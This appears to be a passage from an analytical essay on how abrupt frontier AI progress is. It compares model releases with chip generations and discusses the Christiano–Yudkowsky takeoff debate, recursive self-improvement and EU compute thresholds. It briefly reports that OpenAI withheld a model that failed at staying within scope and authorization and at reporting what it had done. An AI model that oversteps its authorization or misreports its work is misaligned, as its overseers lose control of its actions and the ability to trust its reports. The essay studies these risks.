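The clearest government reaction came after the June release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. ProPakistani reports that Anthropic suspended access to both models after a directive from the US government. This intervention was much more drastic than any faced by earlier record-setters in the table, even though the release moved the ECI by only about one point, less than a month of progress. The index alone would not have identified Fable 5 as the release most likely to provoke a government.

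Access later resumed, and Anthropic now restricts some customers more than others. According to Mediasat, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, both released on 9 November, run on the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and blocks high-risk requests in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos lacks those restrictions and is available only to organizations that Anthropic has vetted. Independent evaluators couldn't test Mythos 5 because Anthropic never released it to the public, so outsiders know less about the version most relevant to security.

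### Finished models that nobody can use

The dates in the first table are release dates, and companies may finish a model long before they release it. For example, Epoch AI lists the release of OpenAI's o3 as April 2025 but its first publication as 20 December 2024, three days after the release of o1. With o3 at the earlier date, the record rises by 17 points in six months, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June to o3 in December, and then by only 3 points over the next seven and a half months, up to GPT-5.

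The same models then look much less evenly spaced. At 15 points a year, a rise of 17 points would take almost 14 months. It took six, so the jump is between seven and eight months, nearly twice the four months found when the series stops at o1. This estimate is uncertain because Epoch tested the version that OpenAI released in April, and the one announced in December may have scored differently.

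OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held the model back in late September because it wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what it had done. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra started to reach customers.

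OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, the last model the public could use. The new model scores 5.2 points higher on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, and nine points higher on a test of scientific work. How much of that gain the unreleased GPT-6.1 Astra had already achieved is unknown outside the company. If it had achieved half, an October release would have given customers two steps of 2.6 points on the first test instead of a single 5.2-point step that came later than OpenAI had planned.

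This resembles Intel's missed release in that a late product makes the next step larger for customers. But Intel couldn't manufacture its 10 nm chips in volume, while OpenAI had a working model that it chose not to sell, so competitors and regulators had no product to examine in the meantime. TechInsights could cut open SMIC's first 7 nm chip because someone was selling it, but outsiders have no equivalent way to inspect a model that stays inside the company.

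FutureSearch estimates that companies now release models every two to six weeks, and argues that they hold back stronger ones for their own research. If so, public releases lag behind the real frontier, though they could still show the right rate of progress as long as the delay stays about the same. A shrinking delay would make progress look faster than it is, and a growing one would make it look slower.

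Safety concerns are now one reason the delays change. Bloomberg also reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only recently, after cutting off the models' internet access. GPT-6.2 Astra came out soon afterwards, so the pause is barely visible in the release dates so far. If it slowed OpenAI's progress, the effect will probably appear in 2027, as a longer wait for a later model or a smaller improvement when it arrives.

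## How far the chip precedent carries over to AI

Chips and AI models both improve in generations, but the generations differ in size, spacing and visibility. The table compares them using figures from the earlier cases. It converts steps into months using a doubling of density every two years for chips and a gain of 15 ECI points a year for AI models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how fast the computing needed for a given AI ability falls, which indicate how much computing a follower needs to catch up.

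| Feature | Chip nodes | Frontier AI models | Surprises likelier in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of step | 1.6 to 2.1 times the density on Intel's chips, or 16 to 26 months of progress | 0.3 to 6.6 ECI points, or up to five months of progress | Chips |
| Cadence | 16 to 37 months | About seven weeks for the median record-holder, nearly a year for GPT-4 | Chips |
| Close rivals | Three since 2018: TSMC, Samsung and Intel | Three record-holders since 2023: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Neither |
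| Published plans | A shared roadmap covering 15 years, until 2015 | No shared roadmap, and some finished models stay private | AI |
| Time for a rival to catch up | Three to five years for SMIC | About three months for OpenAI's rivals, four for DeepSeek | AI, for new entrants |
| Cost of catching up | $14 billion for a leading factory in 2015 | Computing needed for a given ability falls 2.5 to 10 times a year | AI |
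| Reaching users | AMD had 7.1% of the server market 16 months after launching 7 nm chips | Days, once a company decides to release | AI |
| Thresholds | Yield, and the speed of lithography machines | Long tasks in which every step must succeed | Both |

AI's steps are smaller and more frequent than those in chips, so someone who follows the AI frontier every week will be surprised less than someone who followed chips, but few people follow it that closely. The frontier rises by about 15 points a year, more than the 13-point gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. A government that reviews AI annually will find a change of that size every time, while a chip regulator reviewing annually would have missed one node at most.

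Chip progress looked smoother to users because they replaced old machines gradually. But an AI company can move all its customers to a new model in a day, so the average user's model can improve as abruptly as the best one.

New entrants become harder to predict as the computing needed for a given ability falls. If it falls by a factor of three each year, matching a model that takes 10,000 chips a month to train today will take about 370 chips for a month in three years. SMIC needed lithography machines that only a few companies make and that a government could refuse to license, but older AI abilities become available to anyone with a modest number of chips.

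### Christiano's argument for gradual progress

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known case that AI will develop gradually in "Takeoff Speeds" (2018). Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In September 2021 he debated the essay in an online chat with Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who expects a sudden change. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) explains that a slow takeoff would let people test slightly weaker systems and give governments time to react, while a fast one would require safety methods to be ready before anyone could try them on the systems they are meant for.

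The argument has five steps:

1. For most things people want to build, a slightly worse version is easier to build.
2. If many people are trying, and the worse version is almost as good, someone will build it first.
3. Powerful AI is so valuable that many people will try, with a great deal of money, and they will aim directly at making it useful.
4. So before anyone trains a very powerful system, someone will already have trained a slightly weaker one and profited from it.
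5. The weaker systems will therefore transform the economy first. World output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

World output now grows about 2.8% a year, which doubles it about every 25 years. A four-year doubling requires growth of 19% a year and a one-year doubling requires 100%, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be far faster than anything in economic history. Alexander reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

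Christiano put the fourth step in terms of money. He argued that if a company can raise a certain sum to train a system that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half that sum to train a weaker system, which would have transformed the world and earned six months of enormous profits.

How much weaker would it be? Suppose the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, or 1.7-fold in six months. With half the money and the same chip prices, the earlier project has

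1 / (2 × 1.7) = 0.29

of the later one's effective computing. For a rough conversion into ability, GPT-4.5 used 18 times as much computing as GPT-4 and benefited from almost two years of better methods, which makes about 150 times the effective computing. It gained 11.4 ECI points. At that rate, the earlier project would be about three points behind, or a little over two months of recent progress. This rests on a single pair of models, but it suggests that "slightly weaker" is a fair description.

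For the argument to hold, the gap must be small and some company must be able to build the weaker system at the earlier date, so either several developers must be close together or the leader must release often. Customers must also be able to use the weaker system and adopt it quickly enough for six months of sales to matter. AMD gained only 2.6 percentage points of the server market in the year after 2019, despite a large advantage in density, so six months of "absurd profits" would have been impossible in that market.

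Intel's 10 nm node is the chip example that best supports Christiano's view that someone builds a worse version first. Intel aimed to increase density 2.7-fold in one step. TSMC was selling customers a process about half as dense two years before Intel's was available, and then improved it.

EUV lithography fits Christiano's argument less well. For years the machines were too slow for any factory, so there was no profitable weaker version of EUV. Density still rose smoothly because the older 193 nm lithography, which was already good enough to sell, kept improving. The argument holds here if it is about dense chips, which is what customers wanted, but fails if it is about a particular way of making them.

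SMIC's simpler 7 nm chip did not prepare most observers for Huawei's phone. A weaker version of a technology can therefore exist, and even make money, without giving governments much useful warning of a stronger one.

### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky accused Christiano of treating smooth progress as the default and then only asking whether the exceptions applied to AI. He thought Christiano's essay was implicitly comparing AI with competitive manufacturing industries, where many small innovations add up to a steady yearly gain. He preferred comparisons such as the Wright brothers' aeroplane, the atomic bomb, and AlphaFold 2, a protein-folding program that did much better than researchers in the field expected. He accepted the chip record, agreeing that it's hard to get a chip with 50% better transistors ahead of TSMC, but he doubted that powerful AI would follow the same pattern.

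Alexander calls this kind of exchange "reference class tennis", because each side can always find another analogy. Other participants tried to avoid it by asking what would make a jump likely in a given case. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, a summary of a related discussion, describes Rob Bensinger's view that people should have estimated the effect of the first nuclear weapon from nuclear physics and spent little time on the history of steam engines or telescopes. Rohin Shah answered that entirely new physics was a good reason to expect a jump in explosives, but that he saw no comparable reason for AI. Without one, he thought the chance of a large discontinuity might be as low as 5%.

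Shah's test is more useful than either list of examples. Applied to chips, it requires that a new technique bypass the old limits and that something force its first usable version to be far better than what it replaces. EUV met the first condition but not the second, because chipmakers could use it on a few layers and combine it with older machines.

Yudkowsky next objected that smooth inputs need not have smooth effects. A system with 95% of the technology may have much less than 10% of the impact. For example, a self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations still can't be left to drive alone. Alexander illustrates the point with an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while going from 66 to 200 changes society completely, although the rate of progress is the same.

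The chip record supports this objection too, since years of improvement in EUV machines had almost no effect on chips until the machines were fast enough. But the record contains no case where such a threshold made density itself jump. Companies were aiming at density and planned their other choices around it.

Christiano makes a similar distinction about chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky sees human intelligence as evidence that a small change in design can produce a huge change in ability. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a simple change could make them much better at both. Companies, by contrast, aim to make AI useful, so he expects them to have made the easy improvements already.

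This answer applies only to abilities that developers are trying to improve. An ability that nobody is selling can lag for years and then rise quickly as a by-product of other improvements. Dangerous abilities may often develop this way. Claude Mythos Preview, which stood out more in cybersecurity than in general ability, fits this pattern, although coding is a commercial aim and much of hacking is coding.

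Yudkowsky also doubted that weaker systems could earn enough to transform the economy, because regulation would keep them out of housing, medicine and transport. A dangerous system wouldn't need anyone's approval. Christiano thought that factories, computing hardware and research were large enough to drive growth without those sectors. The chip industry is evidence for his view, since it grew enormously by selling to other businesses, but its customers had decades to find uses for each improvement.

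### Whether money makes progress smooth

Christiano's main reply was that the atomic bomb and the early aeroplane belong to a different stage of development. When a few people work on a neglected problem, a new team can leap ahead. As the problem becomes important, investment rises, competitors use up the easy improvements, and the field starts to behave like an industry. He described deep learning in 2021 as a stereotypical case of this, and said its roadmap was not yet as clear as the semiconductor roadmap only because the field was smaller.

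Christiano's example was Go, a board game in which computers had long been weak. He estimated that Google DeepMind's AlphaZero was about 3,200 points stronger than the best program of 2012 on the Elo scale used to rate players. Earlier programs had gained about 200 points a year, so this was 16 years of progress in five, which put AlphaZero 11 years ahead of the trend. He reduced that to about ten years after allowing for extra hardware and inflated ratings. Ten years is just enough for a substantial discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition, even though he was using the case to defend gradual progress. He explained the jump by saying that individual programmers had written Go programs until a large laboratory took up the problem, and he expected nothing similar where companies were already spending as much as they could afford.

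He also said he would move closer to Yudkowsky's view if total research spending jumped from $100 billion over the whole history of the field to $1 trillion in a single year. AI's inputs are still growing more slowly than that, but much faster than the chip industry's did. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies have been growing two- to threefold a year, and the total supply of AI chips 3.3-fold a year. The research effort behind Moore's law grew by about 7% a year. Chipmakers kept density rising steadily with a slow increase in effort, whereas AI companies have kept their trend steady by increasing inputs at a rate they can't sustain for long. The AI trend could therefore bend downwards sooner than the chip trend did, even if the research gets no harder.

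So far the frontier has behaved more as Christiano expected, because no release since 2024 has been as much as three months ahead of the current trend. This is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky than it might seem, because he said in 2021 that he would not be very surprised if AI coding tools stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two. His firmer predictions were about what happens after AI passes a critical level. Christiano fairly complained that such a view couldn't claim credit for past surprises if it made no predictions in advance, but those firmer predictions also can't be proved wrong before AI reaches that level.

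### Chips that design chips

The two-year interval between chip generations never shrank to one year and then to six months, even though engineers design new chips on computers that run on older chips. If better chips speed up chip research, each generation should have helped the next arrive sooner.

Cunningham and colleagues consider how much a technology's yearly improvement increases when its level rises by 1%, with no extra people or money. If the increase is more than 1%, such a loop produces what they call a self-sustaining acceleration. At exactly 1%, growth is exponential, and below 1%, it gradually slows unless someone adds more inputs. They put industries from agriculture to semiconductors well below this 1% threshold, relying on Bloom and colleagues.

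For chips, the margin may have been smaller than that suggests. Research effort rose 18-fold from 1971 to 2014, while density doubled about 21.5 times. Each doubling therefore required

18^(1/21.5) = 1.14

times as much research effort as the one before. If twice the effort gives twice the progress, a 1% rise in density increased the yearly improvement by about 0.8%. Whatever help chip researchers got from better computers is already included in this number, because it comes from the industry's actual results. Feedback existed, but new doublings became harder faster than better chips made them easier.

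The futurist Ray Kurzweil expected Moore's law to continue at its usual pace even after machines became superintelligent. Yudkowsky asked him whether minds that ran a million times as fast as ours would still need a year and a half to produce the next generation of computing hardware. Divided by a million, that interval is 47 seconds. The two-year doubling reflects the speed of the people doing the work, so it would change if much faster minds replaced them.

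A milder version has researchers who run on the chips they design, and whose speed doubles with density. The first doubling takes two years. The second needs 14% more research from minds twice as fast, so it takes 1.14 years, and the third takes about eight months. The total time for any number of doublings never exceeds

2 / (1 − 1.14/2) = 4.7 years

In this case, physical work would prevent a runaway even though increasing difficulty alone would not. Suppose each two-year cycle includes half a year of building machines and processing test wafers, which faster thinking can't shorten. Then no generation can take less than six months, and progress can speed up at most fourfold. The history of EUV suggests that the physical share is large, since engineers had to build and run light sources to find out why they were too dim. Alexander also notes that other inputs would dominate long before a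 cycle shrank to seconds.

For fifty years, better chips gave engineers better tools, but the engineers didn't think any faster. The chip record therefore provides little evidence about what happens when the researchers themselves improve.

### AI that improves AI

Physical work slows AI research less than it slows chip development, because much of AI research is writing and testing software. Its nearest equivalent to the wafer is the experiment. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing for final training runs in 2024 and the rest for experiments and unreleased models. Automated researchers that think faster would still have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

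Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI feedback would become self-sustaining if each extra ECI point raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate that the actual effect since the launch of AI coding agents has been about 9%. At 15 points a year, a 9% gain per point multiplies research productivity by 3.6 annually, and a 15% gain multiplies it by 8.1. They base the 9% on AI engineers' reports of how much the tools help them, call it a back-of-the-envelope figure, and say there is ample evidence that the effect has been growing. The estimate gives reasonable grounds for doubting that a runaway is under way now, but it is weak evidence that one can't happen soon.

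Feedback below the threshold still speeds up progress. If the loop has strength k, where 1 is the threshold, long-run progress in their model is 1/(1 − k) times as fast as it would be without feedback. The ratio of 9 to 15 gives a k of 0.6, which makes progress 2.5 times as fast. At 0.8 it would be five times as fast, and at 0.9 ten times. These rates take time to build up, but they imply that progress should speed up noticeably before the loop can sustain itself. The ECI rose at a fairly steady 14 or 15 points a year up to September 2026, so either the effect has been slow to arrive or research has been getting harder at the same time.

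Yudkowsky rejected the idea that mediocre self-improvement in AI would give a long warning before powerful self-improvement. His example was a nuclear pile, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split others. The reaction dies out if each fission causes 0.999 more on average, but grows without limit if it causes 1.001. Christiano replied that an AI able to transform itself in a day would come years after one that needed much longer, and that AI would take over the work gradually as its contribution overtook the human one.

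Whether crossing the critical point is gradual or abrupt depends largely on how long each generation takes. After 10,000 generations, a multiplication factor of 0.999 leaves less than a ten-thousandth of the original reaction, while a factor of 1.001 makes it more than 20,000 times larger. A nuclear pile can go through that many generations in minutes. The median AI record lasted seven weeks, and at that pace 10,000 generations would take over 1,300 years. Even with a factor of 1.1, the size of each improvement would take about a year to double. At today's pace, crossing the critical point would be almost imperceptible. It would become abrupt if AI systems could improve themselves without waiting for a new training run, or if the factor rose well above one within a few generations.

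*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a mathematical model of the same loop, also finds that a system can enter the self-amplifying state before anyone sees progress accelerate, and that rapid progress can occur outside that state. In the model, improvements that pass between organizations can make the whole field self-amplifying even when no single organization is. Suppose each of three companies has a loop of strength 0.6 and gains another 0.25 from each of the other two. Together they reach 1.1, which is above the threshold, but an auditor who examined any one company in isolation would find it safely below. Chipmakers also shared improvements, through common toolmakers and roadmaps, but their field never became self-amplifying.

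A runaway may also be brief. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model training more than others, which would produce "growth spurts". If two processes each use half of the computing and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the total falls to

0.5/10 + 0.5 = 0.55

of its old level, a gain of 1.8 times. Even an infinite improvement in that process would give only a factor of two. SRAM limits chips in the same way when logic shrinks and memory doesn't. A spurt could still look like a jump to everyone outside the company, and it might improve an AI's skill at research without improving its other work much, so that economic output stayed on trend while the research frontier moved.

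### Legal lines in computing power

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies general-purpose AI models partly by an input to training, the amount of computation. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A chip that does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need about 800 years to reach this threshold, and 10,000 such chips would need about a month. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets a threshold ten times as high.

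Like the US rule on 16/14 nm factories, the threshold of 10^25 operations is easy to check but slightly arbitrary, since nothing special happens to a model at that point. But developers know how much computing they plan to use before they begin, while nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists. Operations are also better defined than node names.

The ability that corresponds to a fixed computing threshold rises over time. If the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a developer could match a model trained with exactly the threshold amount by using 1.1 × 10^24 operations two years later. At tenfold a year, the fastest rate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 10^23 would be enough. Meanwhile companies have more chips, so ordinary commercial models increasingly exceed the threshold. It then covers more and more models that are far behind the frontier, and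 misses new ones as capable as those that first worried the legislators. The 14 nm threshold also fell further behind the frontier, but it kept covering every process denser than the ones it was written for.

Chipmakers got around the expected limits of their machines by printing each layer several times. AI developers can similarly get more from a given training budget, such as by letting a model reason for longer before it answers. GPT-4.5 scored below the reasoning model o1 despite its very large training run, so a rule based only on training can rank two models in the wrong order of ability. Such a rule also can't distinguish Claude Fable 5.2 from the less restricted Mythos 5.2, since both run on the same model.

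These errors do less harm in the EU than they did under the chip controls. A factory that crossed the 16/14 nm line lost access to foreign equipment, which gave it a strong reason to hide its progress. A developer that crosses 10^25 operations takes on extra duties but can keep selling its model, and it can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk. Some developers may still stop just short of the line, but developers have less to gain from secrecy than chip factories did.

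The Act also lets the Commission change the threshold, and designate a model below it based on other criteria, including the model's abilities and number of users. The US government fixed its chip rules too, but some of the changes took two years. At its old pace, the chip industry advanced about one node in that time. AI advances about 30 ECI points, more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the Commission would have to designate individual models much faster than regulators have usually revised their thresholds.
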